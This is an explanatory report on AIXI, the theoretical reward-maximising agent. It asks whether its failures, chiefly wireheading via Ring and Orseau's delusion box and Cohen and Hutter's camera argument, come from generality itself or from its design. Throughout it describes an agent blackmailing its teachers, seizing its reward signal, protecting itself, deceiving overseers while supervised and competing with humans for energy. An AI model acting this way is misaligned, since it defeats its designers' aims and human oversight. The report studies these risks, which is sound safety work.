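# Whether reward-maximising universal agents misbehave by nature, and what this shows about general intelligence

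## What is a universal reward-maximising agent, and what is in dispute about its failures?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act in any environment a computer program could generate, and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The name combines AI with the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's beliefs about the world. No computer can run AIXI, because it requires a calculation that no program can finish. Researchers study it because the definition is exact enough to support proofs about how such an agent would behave. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent that learns from reward.

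Many of the results about AIXI describe failures. On the usual analysis, AIXI would take over its own reward signal if it could, it cannot represent itself as a physical object that might break, and an unlucky set of starting beliefs can trap it permanently. Some people conclude that AIXI is not a general intelligence. Others conclude that any agent of comparable generality would behave the same way, which would make these failures a warning about advanced AI. Testing either conclusion requires knowing which part of AIXI's definition produces which failure, so this report describes those parts first.

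In this report, a universal agent is any agent whose beliefs give some weight to every computable environment (one whose behaviour a program could generate). AIXI is the universal agent that maximises expected total reward.

### The loop, the prior and the action rule

In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, illustrates this loop with a coin game. The environment tosses two 50-cent coins, the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, the player should always guess 1, which wins half the time. With biased coins, another guess may win more often, and a player who can learn will discover this. The agent's one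 fixed aim is to collect reward, and the process outside it that gives out the reward determines what it must do to get it.

AIXI starts out not knowing which environment it faces. It considers every program that takes actions as input and prints observations and rewards as output, and it gives each program $q$ a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting, called the universal prior, goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. It quantifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next.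 The polynomial takes longer to write down, so the universal prior gives it less weight.

AIXI then learns by elimination. It drops any program whose output differs from what the agent has seen, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Solomonoff proved that this works very well for pure prediction. As Hutter (2003) restates the theorem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the expected squared errors, summed over an infinite sequence, are at most a constant plus about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. The theorem covers sequences that the predictor observes but does not influence. Hutter says that no comparable guarantee can hold for an agent whose actions change what happens next.

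The last ingredient is a horizon: the agent has a lifetime of $m$ cycles and cares about the sum of rewards up to the end of it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

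Here $a$ is an action and $e$ is a percept, which consists of one cycle's observation and reward $r$. The subscript $1{:}m$ marks the sequence from the first cycle to the last, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The final sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the agent's past and then continue into one particular future. The square bracket contains the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the agent might perceive at each later cycle, on the assumption that it will respond with its best action.

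AIXI considers every computable world that fits the past and weights each by its simplicity. For each available action, it works out how much reward the best plan starting with that action would bring on average across the weighted worlds, then takes the action with the highest average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI more compactly as the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that does best in a single mixture of all candidate environments, combined according to their weights.

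### One decision by hand

Suppose a device has two buttons, left and right, and the agent runs for four cycles. AIXI weighs infinitely many programs, but three with invented lengths are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first cycle the rule selects left, mainly because program A has the most weight and predicts a reward of 1 for it. The device returns a reward of 0.5, which rules out A. B and C both fit this result, and B still has twice the weight of C, so the agent now gives B a probability of 2/3 and C 1/3.

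Three cycles remain. Pressing left again brings 0.5 and no information, since B and C give the same reward for that button. The best plan that begins this way is worth 1.5 in total. If the agent presses right and C is the true program (probability 1/3), it gets 1 now and can keep pressing right, for a total of 3. If B is true (probability 2/3), it gets nothing now, goes back to left for the last two cycles, and ends with 1. Pressing right is therefore worth 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/3 on average, or about 1.67, which is more than 1.5, so AIXI presses right.

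With only one cycle left, AIXI would make the opposite choice from the same beliefs, because the expected reward is 0.5 for left and 1/3 for right. So AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It experiments when, by its own estimate of the odds, enough cycles remain for the information to increase its total reward.

That estimate depends on the program lengths. Had C been 6 bits long, its probability after the first cycle would have been 1/9, the gamble would have been worth about 1.22, and the agent would have kept pressing left for the rest of its life without learning what the right button does. Program lengths depend on the choice of $U$, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. In 2003 Hutter thought this dependence was slight and called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Researchers who later studied bad priors, including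 Hutter himself, have taken the dependence much more seriously.

### A solution that no machine can run

Hutter introduced AIXI in March 2000 in a 62-page report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and gave the full mathematical treatment in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI combines decision theory, which specifies how an agent should act once it knows the probabilities, with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies probabilities when the true ones are unknown. It uses Solomonoff's universal prior in place of the true probabilities that decision theory requires.

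Hutter called AIXI a formal solution to the problem of artificial intelligence. A footnote in the 2000 report defines a formal solution as a rigorous mathematical definition that uniquely specifies the answer, so he was not claiming to have a working program. He thought such a definition was worth having because unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not, by itself, produce a good driver, since nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver solves. AIXI was meant to supply the missing problem statement and leave only questions of computation. By 2012 Hutter was putting "solution" in quotation marks, but he still argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and probably better than any other unbiased agent.

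*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In a given environment, plenty of agents may beat AIXI, such as one built for that environment. The 2003 account makes a broader claim, that AIXI is universally optimal in the sense that no other program learns significantly faster, but presents this as something Hutter expected, not as a theorem.

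No computer, however fast, can run AIXI exactly. Applying its rule exactly requires knowing which programs reproduce the agent's history, but some programs stop producing output partway through and run forever. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow, so the sum of weights is never final. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at the next action and will eventually settle on the right one, but we can't tell when it has.

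He also constructed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only policies of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each policy must give an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring. AIXI*tl* admits only policies that have a formal proof, of limited length, that they never overestimate this reward. In every cycle it runs all the admitted policies and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that the resulting agent ranks at least as high, by these estimates, as any policy within the limits that has such a proof. The guarantee does not cover policies that act well but lack a proof. The running time per cycle is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, and for *l* = 1,000 the second factor has 302 digits. Looser approximations are practical to run, and one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and Pac-Man by trial and error, without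 being given the rules.

### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same machinery into a measure. Their informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the formal one gives an agent with policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Legg–Hutter intelligence is therefore average reward over all these environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it gets little reward outside chess, which is one environment of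 small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

AIXI gets the highest possible score, but this is weak evidence that it is intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* explains that the measure descends from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter built to reflect AIXI's equations, so the result could hardly have been different. Anyone who doubts that AIXI is intelligent can doubt the measure for the same reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. Legg and Veness (2011) also note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score can be computed only in the limit, which makes it awkward as the basis of an actual test.

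### Whose failure?

In the 2012 article, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its reward combines the state of its battery and body parts with marks from human teachers. If the robot discovers that threatening the teachers brings better marks, it will blackmail them. This helps it maximise its marks, but its builders had hoped for a useful machine.

Whether this is a failure depends on the standard. An agent fails by the designer's standard when it does not do what its designer wanted, and by its own standard when it does not achieve what it maximises. The threatening robot fails only by the designer's standard. In Hutter's 2003 account, people supply the reward because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", but the action rule contains only the reward $r$, with no term for what anyone wanted.

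The agent's own standard could concern either the reward it expects or the reward it actually collects. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying Yes and loses it by saying No. After a dozen rounds any sensible player will keep saying Yes, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in round 13. Yes is still a good choice given what the player knows. AIXI always chooses well in this sense, because it is defined to pick whatever its beliefs rate highest, so it could never fail a standard based only on expected reward. An agent can fail a standard based on the reward it actually collects, and above all on whether it keeps missing reward that another learner in its place would have found.

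Wireheading means taking control of the signal that measures success instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. The word recalls experiments from the 1950s. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes how rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry of their own brains did so instead of eating. Reward hacking is the wider category of scoring well in ways the designer did not intend, whether or not the agent controls the signal. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for each gram of dust it picks up would be reward hacking if it emptied its bag on the floor and vacuumed the same dust again, and wireheading if it rewired the scale to show the maximum.

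### The failures and the three views

AIXI's reported failures fall into three groups.

*Control of reward.* The action rule counts all reward, regardless of how it arises. An agent that could manipulate the source of its reward, or rewrite its own inputs with a hypothetical device called a delusion box, therefore appears to have every reason to do so.

*Ignorance of itself.* AIXI is a dualist agent, meaning that it exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. Any real machine is a physical part of the world it acts in, which makes it an embedded agent.

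*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can misbehave drastically if the universal machine that defines its prior is an unlucky or adversarial choice. An agent that expects an action to end in disaster may never try it, and so may never learn that it was wrong.

Control of reward is mainly a failure by the designer's standard, while the other two groups of failures can make the agent itself lose reward. Researchers also dispute some of the facts. In 2003 Hutter expected that an AIXI whose reward served its survival would probably leave its reward input alone, much as most people avoid hard drugs. In 2012 he still answered "Likely no" to the question of whether AIXI would hack its reward system, but he referred readers to a paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that finds several kinds of advanced agents doing so.

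A separate dispute is about what the failures mean, and it has three positions. This report names them for convenience, and no group of researchers has adopted the names.

The disqualification view holds that AIXI's failures show it is not a general intelligence. This view is false if an agent can fail in these ways and still have everything general intelligence requires. Whether it can depends partly on whether one accepts Legg and Hutter's definition or a rival. The view is also harder to defend if people, the standard example of general intelligence, fail in the same ways.

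According to the shared-feature view, any sufficiently general agent would fail in the same ways, and AIXI is just the one simple enough to analyse. Hutter, for example, said that the manipulation of human teachers has "nothing specifically to do with AIXI", since any intelligence superior to ours could do it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a related argument that AIXI would "arguably" seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. An agent as general as AIXI that clearly lacked the failure in question would refute the shared-feature view.

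The design-specific view traces each failure to a replaceable part of AIXI, such as the reward input, the wall between agent and environment, or the prior. If that is right, the failures support neither of the other conclusions. Some replacements already exist in theory. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI to other utility functions, which score whole histories or states of the world and need not use a reward input. *A Model-Free Universal AI* changes how the agent learns, so that it predicts its future reward directly, without a model of the environment. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that Ring and Orseau found, in a single paper, that some types of agent wirehead and others resist it. The view is false if some failure remains whichever parts are replaced, or if the only repair that removes it also makes the agent less general.

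The disqualification and shared-feature views conflict. If every sufficiently general agent has a certain failure, and that failure disqualifies an agent from being a general intelligence, then general intelligence is impossible, which hardly anyone in the dispute believes. The design-specific view could be right about some failures and wrong about others. For example, an agent given a different goal might no longer try to seize the reward signal but still have no safe way to find out what an untried button does.

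## Why would AIXI take control of its own reward?

AIXI values reward equally whatever its source, so it would choose an action that kept its reward at the maximum for life over ordinary work that earned less. It is less clear whether AIXI would ever believe that such an action exists, or how confident it would have to be before it gave up ordinary work to try it.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses a thought experiment to study confidence. It divides the world into an inner environment, which contains everything the designer cares about, and a delusion box. Every observation and reward from the inner environment passes through the box before it reaches the agent.

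Each action has two parts. One is an ordinary action, such as turning a wheel, that goes to the inner environment. The other is a program that the box runs on whatever the inner environment has just sent. If the inner environment sends $o^e_t$ in cycle $t$ and the agent has supplied the program $d_t$, the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The initial program returns its input unchanged, so the agent gets true readings at the start.

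Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a half-clean floor. It can send the box a program that changes the reward to 1 and leaves the camera picture unchanged. The robot then receives the highest possible reward while still seeing a half-clean floor.

AIXI can learn to do this without a concept of cheating. The box and the inner environment together form a computable environment, and AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. It has to discover that certain actions bring a reward of 1, much as a player of the coin game discovers that the coins are biased. Ring and Orseau intend the box to represent real shortcuts, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

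### How confident must the agent be?

Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it would get without using the box in a world that contains it. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the per-cycle value of using the box with a high estimate of the per-cycle value of ignoring it.

Using the box is worth at least $P \times 1$, because the box pays 1 if it exists and, at worst, the attempt earns nothing if it does not. Honest work is worth at most $Pr + (1-P) \times 1$, because it earns $r$ if the box exists and cannot earn more than 1 otherwise. The agent will therefore use the box once

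$$P > Pr + (1 - P).$$

Collecting the terms in $P$ on the left gives $P(2 - r) > 1$, and so

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per cycle, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already earns close to the maximum has little to gain from the box, so it must be surer that the box is there.

The agent may switch much earlier than this, because Ring and Orseau deliberately make the comparison unfavourable to the box. They assume that honest work earns the maximum reward of 1 in a world without the box, and that the agent gets nothing if it tries a box that is not there. So they claim only that the agent uses the box "no later than" the threshold.

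Milder assumptions, which are not theirs, give a very different figure. Suppose honest work earns $r$ whether or not the box exists, one attempt settles the matter, and a failed attempt costs one cycle's reward. With $m$ cycles left, trying the box is worth $Pm + (1-P)(m-1)r$ on average, and honest work is worth $mr$. Trying the box pays when

$$P > \frac{r}{m(1-r) + r}.$$

For $r = 0.5$ this simplifies to $1/(m+1)$, so with 100 cycles left a probability of about 1% is enough. For $r = 0.9$ and 100 cycles, the required probability is about 8%. The agent in the earlier example pressed an unfamiliar button for the same reason, since a failed experiment loses the reward from one cycle while a successful one raises the reward in every remaining cycle.

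Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and their support for them "arguments", to distinguish them from more rigorous theorems and proofs. The algebra here is sound, and the weak point is a footnote's assumption that the agent has already explored its environment and that its probability for the box has risen as high as the argument needs. AIXI may not get that far, because *From AGI to ASI* notes that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. An AIXI that found steady work with a reward of 0.9 early on, and gave the box a tiny probability, might never use the box. The designer could not rely on this, since it would depend on the agent's prior and on what it happened to try first.

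### Why the agent would protect itself

Nothing in this thought experiment can harm the agent, so it risks little by using the box. Hutter's early expectation that AIXI would avoid tampering with its reward input, as most people avoid hard drugs, makes most sense if tampering endangers the agent. Ring and Orseau point out that their agent, unlike a drug user, can still reason and receive information about the world after it has set its own reward. They then consider how it would use that information if it could be harmed.

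In this second model, the text of the agent's program is part of the inner environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever the text currently contains. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 in each cycle where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically.

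The argument needs special conditions. The agent's program can only be its original one or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent must be able to use the box to alter its reward while still seeing the true state of the world through the rest of its observation. It must also already know the true environment. Under these conditions, an intact agent always sets its reward to 1, and an agent that has turned into the simpleton always gets 0. Reward and survival then coincide in every cycle, so the same actions maximise both.

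Ring and Orseau expect an agent that still has to learn its environment to eventually behave the same way, but they do not derive this. The restriction to two programs matters more, because if something could rewrite the agent as a different program that also kept the reward at 1, the agent would lose no reward and would have no reason to resist. In general, the argument supports protecting the reward signal, and it supports self-preservation only where keeping the signal high depends on the agent's own program.

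*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It adds that an agent that expects to tamper with its reward later already has a reason to avoid being switched off and to deceive the people who could stop it. Such an agent would first acquire enough power to tamper safely. Good behaviour under supervision would therefore be weak evidence that it had no plan to seize its reward.

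### A score read by a camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has come to suspect the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent would have reason to do so, because it can never tell from its rewards whether it should improve something in the world or just obtain the reward signal.

Their example starts with a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the box is magic to set aside a separate problem, that people have no reliable way to measure how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will raise the number by improving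 the world.

After a while, two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Under the display hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the display, and under the camera hypothesis, it equals the number in front of the camera. These numbers have always been the same because the camera has always faced the display. AIXI represents each hypothesis as a program, and as long as both programs match the history, their relative weights stay the same however long the record grows.

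The agent can run an experiment to test whether its reward is the number on the display or the number the camera records. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter for The Conversation, describes a simple one in which the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the display and the camera. If the display shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, which rules out the display hypothesis. From then on, it tries to maximise the number the camera records, and the state of the world matters to it only as far as it affects that number.

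The experiment can only favour the camera hypothesis. The machine does take its reward from the camera, so no observation can refute that hypothesis. A more elaborate feedback system would not change this, because some physical process must still deliver the number to the agent, and the agent can form a hypothesis about that process. If the designers made a mistake, it was to expect an accurate learner to settle on a false account of where its reward comes from.

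AIXI's preference for short programs may delay the experiment. Suppose the camera hypothesis takes 10 more bits to write down than the display hypothesis, and the agent considers only these two. It then gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1/1,025. If honest work earns 0.5 and the experiment loses at most one cycle's reward, the formula $1/(m+1)$ applies again, and the experiment is worth doing when more than 1,024 cycles remain. Each extra bit roughly doubles that number. With a difference of 100 bits, the agent would need about $10^{30}$ remaining cycles, so a prior that favours the display hypothesis strongly enough would protect the camera in practice.

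The problem also disappears if the agent already knows how its environment works. In the interview, Cohen contrasts the camera example with chess and Go programs, whose designers can supply all the rules. These programs don't need to guess where their reward comes from. Nobody can supply a complete set of rules for the real world, and AIXI by definition starts without one.

### Which assumptions are open to doubt?

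In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument. For each one, he estimates the chance that it fails in some minimum share of very advanced agents, counting only agents whose builders don't try to avoid it. He says the figures are deliberately optimistic, so his real estimates of failure may be lower.

| Assumption | Cohen's estimate |
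|---|---|
| The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | 10% chance that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% of agents |
| The agent has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal | 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% of agents |
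| An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible, and costs little according to both | 30% chance that it fails for at least 30% of agents |
| If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably manage it | 15% chance that it fails for at least 10% of agents |
| An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win | 5% chance that it fails for at least 1% of agents |

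By these estimates, the most doubtful assumptions are that the agent learns rationally, that it has no strong built-in bias, and that experiments lose it little reward. AIXI satisfies the first by definition, because its action rule weighs the reward an experiment would lose against the value of the information it would bring. Other agents might not, and Cohen has designed a theoretical pessimistic agent that doesn't. He also mentions systems whose training keeps them close to human behaviour, though he expects that method to become much less useful once agents outperform people.

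The assumption about built-in bias is harder to assess for AIXI. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably have a huge bias towards the simple view that reward comes from winning at chess. The rival view, that reward comes from the memory cell that records the result, takes far longer to describe because it includes the Earth and a computer on it. He replies that economically useful agents will mostly deal with the real world and need a detailed model of it anyway, so they will need little extra description to include the memory cell. He also argues that an agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses without evidence would probably be less competent in general. This is plausible for agents that people select for their performance. But the choice of universal machine $U$ determines AIXI's bias, so the assumption may hold for one version of AIXI and fail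 for another.

How much the agent loses by running the experiment depends mainly on its horizon. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no use for information that only helps later, and at $m = 1$ the formula for $r = 0.5$ requires a probability of one half. Cohen therefore regards short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the argument. He also discusses agents that stop learning at some point and so have no reason to experiment. AIXI differs from both because it plans further ahead and keeps learning.

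The assumption about what an agent can achieve also has an exception in Cohen's own work. He has proposed sealing an agent and its human operator in a room until each task ends, and designing the agent to maximise only the reward it receives during that task. It might then be possible to prove that the agent cannot reach the source of its reward. He doubts that many developers would make the effort.

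Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would do more than cover the display with paper. It would also try to make sure that the camera saw a 1 for ever, and it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans. They conclude that people would end up competing with it for every usable joule on Earth.

The camera example alone does not support the prediction of catastrophe. The agent must also be able to gain enormous power and defeat human opposition, and must plan far enough ahead for a small increase in the camera's safety to be worth the effort. An AIXI with only a few cycles left would tape a 1 over the display and gain nothing by building a fortress to protect the camera. Wireheading is therefore much better supported than catastrophe, although a very long horizon makes both more likely.

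A common objection is that systems trained with reward need not aim at reward. This does not apply to AIXI, which is defined to maximise reward, but it matters a great deal for how far the argument extends to other systems.

### Wireheading in a maze

Aslanides (2016) wrote *AIXIJS*, a browser demonstration of several universal agents and their variants. His version of AIXI considers a limited set of possible environments and judges each plan by sampling some of its possible outcomes.

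In the wireheading demonstration, the agent explores a small maze in search of a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a blue tile that, if the agent steps on it, changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser normally until the blue tile was within six steps, then went directly to the blue tile. After that, every action gave the same enormous reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

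Majha, Sarkar and Zagami extended this software in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019). They distinguish six things an agent might tamper with, which a cleaning robot can illustrate.

| What the agent changes | How a cleaning robot might do it | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored reward with the highest number | Yes |
| Reward function | Make every state of the room count as clean | Yes |
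| Observation | Feed itself a picture of a clean room | Yes |
| Observation function | Alter its camera so that any room looks clean | Yes |
| Belief | Edit its memory to record that the room is clean | No |
| Belief-update rule | Rewrite its code so that any evidence points to a clean room | No |

Which of these brings the most reward depends on how the designer calculates it. The robot gains nothing by altering what it sees if the reward depends directly on the true state of the room, but it does gain if the reward depends on its observations. Calculating the reward from the robot's beliefs removes the advantage of closing its eyes, since it may still believe the dirt is there. But a robot that can edit its own memory can change that belief.

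Majha and colleagues ran the four simulations on square grids from 7 to 20 tiles wide, with a different version of the blue tile for each kind of tampering. The agents tampered in all four. Some missed the chance to tamper because they had too little computing power, but they tampered consistently once they planned far enough ahead.

Majha and colleagues also describe AIXI as a dualist agent that cannot influence its own rewards or observations. This seems to contradict Ring and Orseau because the two papers draw the agent's boundary differently. Ring and Orseau treat the equipment that carries the reward as part of the environment, so AIXI can act on it without being a physical part of the world. Majha and colleagues treat it as part of the agent. On either account, only an embedded agent could edit its own beliefs, and exact AIXI cannot because it calculates them outside its environment.

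These experiments show that the reasoning still works in running software, and that the length of the agent's plans matters. They provide little independent evidence that a general agent would wirehead, because the software searches for the plan with the most reward and the designers placed an action worth $10^{16}$ in the maze. The agents also did not have to discover what the blue tile did. They started with the whole map except for the dispenser's position, and Aslanides's agent headed for a blue tile before ever stepping on one. The demonstrations therefore leave out the discovery step, which Ring and Orseau assume and Cohen and colleagues try to justify.

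The software is also an imperfect guide to AIXI. In a different experiment, Aslanides found that agents seeking unpredictable observations collected more reward than his version of AIXI. He had expected that no agent with the same starting beliefs would collect more reward than AIXI. He did not strongly suspect either the planning method or a programming error, and he left the result unexplained.

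Toy worlds are more informative when wireheading is not the best way to get reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, received a reward for relieving a simulated need, with a limit on the total they could earn. Solving the task was the best choice at every setting tested, but in both tasks the agents relieved the need and ended the episode without solving the task. Exact AIXI would not knowingly make this mistake, because it tampers only when it expects tampering to bring more reward.

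### Failure for the designer, success for the agent

A cleaning robot that uses the delusion box fails to do what its designer wanted, but it could hardly earn more reward, since no policy earns more than 1 per cycle. Ring and Orseau remark that, from its own perspective, the agent "is just doing its job". *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* calls reward hijacking "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

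The agent can still lose reward if it is wrong about the box, for instance by giving up work that earns high reward to look for a box that does not exist. Better learning would correct that mistaken belief, but it would not stop the agent from using a box that does exist. A more capable agent would be more likely to find the box and better at keeping people away from it.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents because they have an incentive to wirehead, or take control of their own reward. They propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about a utility function, with a constraint on its actions that removes this incentive. The proposal changes what the agent maximises but not its ability to learn and plan.

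Legg–Hutter intelligence scores an agent by the reward it receives, which is also what the agent tries to maximise. Reward from the box counts the same as reward from cleaning, so a robot that kept cleaning for 0.5 per cycle would score lower in that environment than one that used the box.

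## Do equally general agents with other goals do the same?

AIXI combines a universal prior with the goal of maximising reward, and only the goal gives it a reason to use a delusion box. One can therefore test the shared-feature view by keeping the prior and replacing the goal. If every agent with AIXI's prior took control of its own inputs, whatever its goal, generality would look responsible, but a single clear exception would show that it isn't.

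Ring and Orseau compared universal agents with different goals in the paper that introduced the delusion box. In their formula for such an agent, the designer chooses a utility function and a horizon function, which sets how much each future cycle counts. AIXI's utility is its latest reward. Ring and Orseau also consider agents that seek a goal, correct predictions or knowledge.

### Goals that a false picture can satisfy

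The goal-seeking agent scores 1 in the cycle when its observations meet some condition, and it can score only once. Each cycle of delay halves the value of success. Suppose a cleaning robot's goal is to see a clean floor. Cleaning takes 10 cycles, so success is worth $2^{-10}$. If a delusion box existed, it could show the robot a picture of a clean floor after one cycle, which would be worth $2^{-1}$.

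Let $P$ again be the agent's probability that the box exists. Let $n$ be the smallest number of cycles in which false observations could meet the condition, and $l$ the number that honest work takes. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the box no later than when

$$P > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

For the cleaning robot the threshold is $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%. It is this low largely because each cycle of delay halves the value of success. If each cycle reduced that value by only 1%, the same comparison would give a threshold of about 91%. As with AIXI, the threshold falls if a failed attempt loses only one cycle. Even with the 1% reduction, the robot would then try the box at a probability of about 10%.

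The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It learns by elimination, as AIXI does. In the simplest case, with two possible observations, each wrong prediction rules out at least half the remaining weight of programs. The agent can therefore make about 1,000 errors in a world whose program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ before it has learned everything.

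The agent makes fewer errors before learning that the world contains a delusion box, because many programs contain one and their combined weight is larger. If that weight were $2^{-50}$, about 50 errors would be enough. The agent could then program the box to send it only zeros and avoid up to 950 further errors.

Neither agent has a reward input, so removing that input does not solve the problem. Both agents also have to give up more than AIXI does, because they must replace what they observe of the room, while AIXI can overwrite its reward and still see the room.

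This matters if something in the environment can rewrite the agent's program. The goal-seeking agent might make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must study its surroundings to survive, and studying them means making prediction errors.

### An agent that has no use for the box

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Its utility is minus the total weight of the programs that still fit its history, measured at some distant future cycle. A delusion box does not help, because the agent wrote the program that the box runs. The output can confirm that the box works, but every remaining program that contains such a box predicts the same output, so the output cannot help the agent tell them apart. The agent has to observe the real environment to rule out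 more of them.

The same motive can lead the agent to try actions that an AIXI might never try. In the earlier two-button example, an AIXI that gave program C a length of 6 bits pressed left for the rest of its life. A knowledge-seeking agent with the same beliefs would press right, because the remaining programs disagree only about that button.

Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box consistently, so it might still try the box. Their argument is about an agent that already knows the true environment. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

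The definition has a weakness when observations are random. Every program in the agent's list is deterministic, so each toss of a fair coin rules out programs that hold about half the remaining weight. An agent that valued ruling out programs could satisfy its goal by watching coin tosses for ever. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter addressed this problem in 2013 with a knowledge-seeking agent for environments that involve chance. Its hypotheses can include probabilities, and it values information about which hypothesis is true. Once it is sure that a coin is fair, another toss has no value because it doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

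The knowledge-seeking agent is the clearest evidence against the shared-feature view of input control. It has AIXI's prior and planning method, yet it has no reason to deceive itself. Someone who accepts Legg–Hutter intelligence as the measure of generality could object that this agent is less general than AIXI, because it ignores reward and would earn it only by accident. That objection makes reward-seeking part of the definition of generality, so it is hardly evidence that general agents seek reward.

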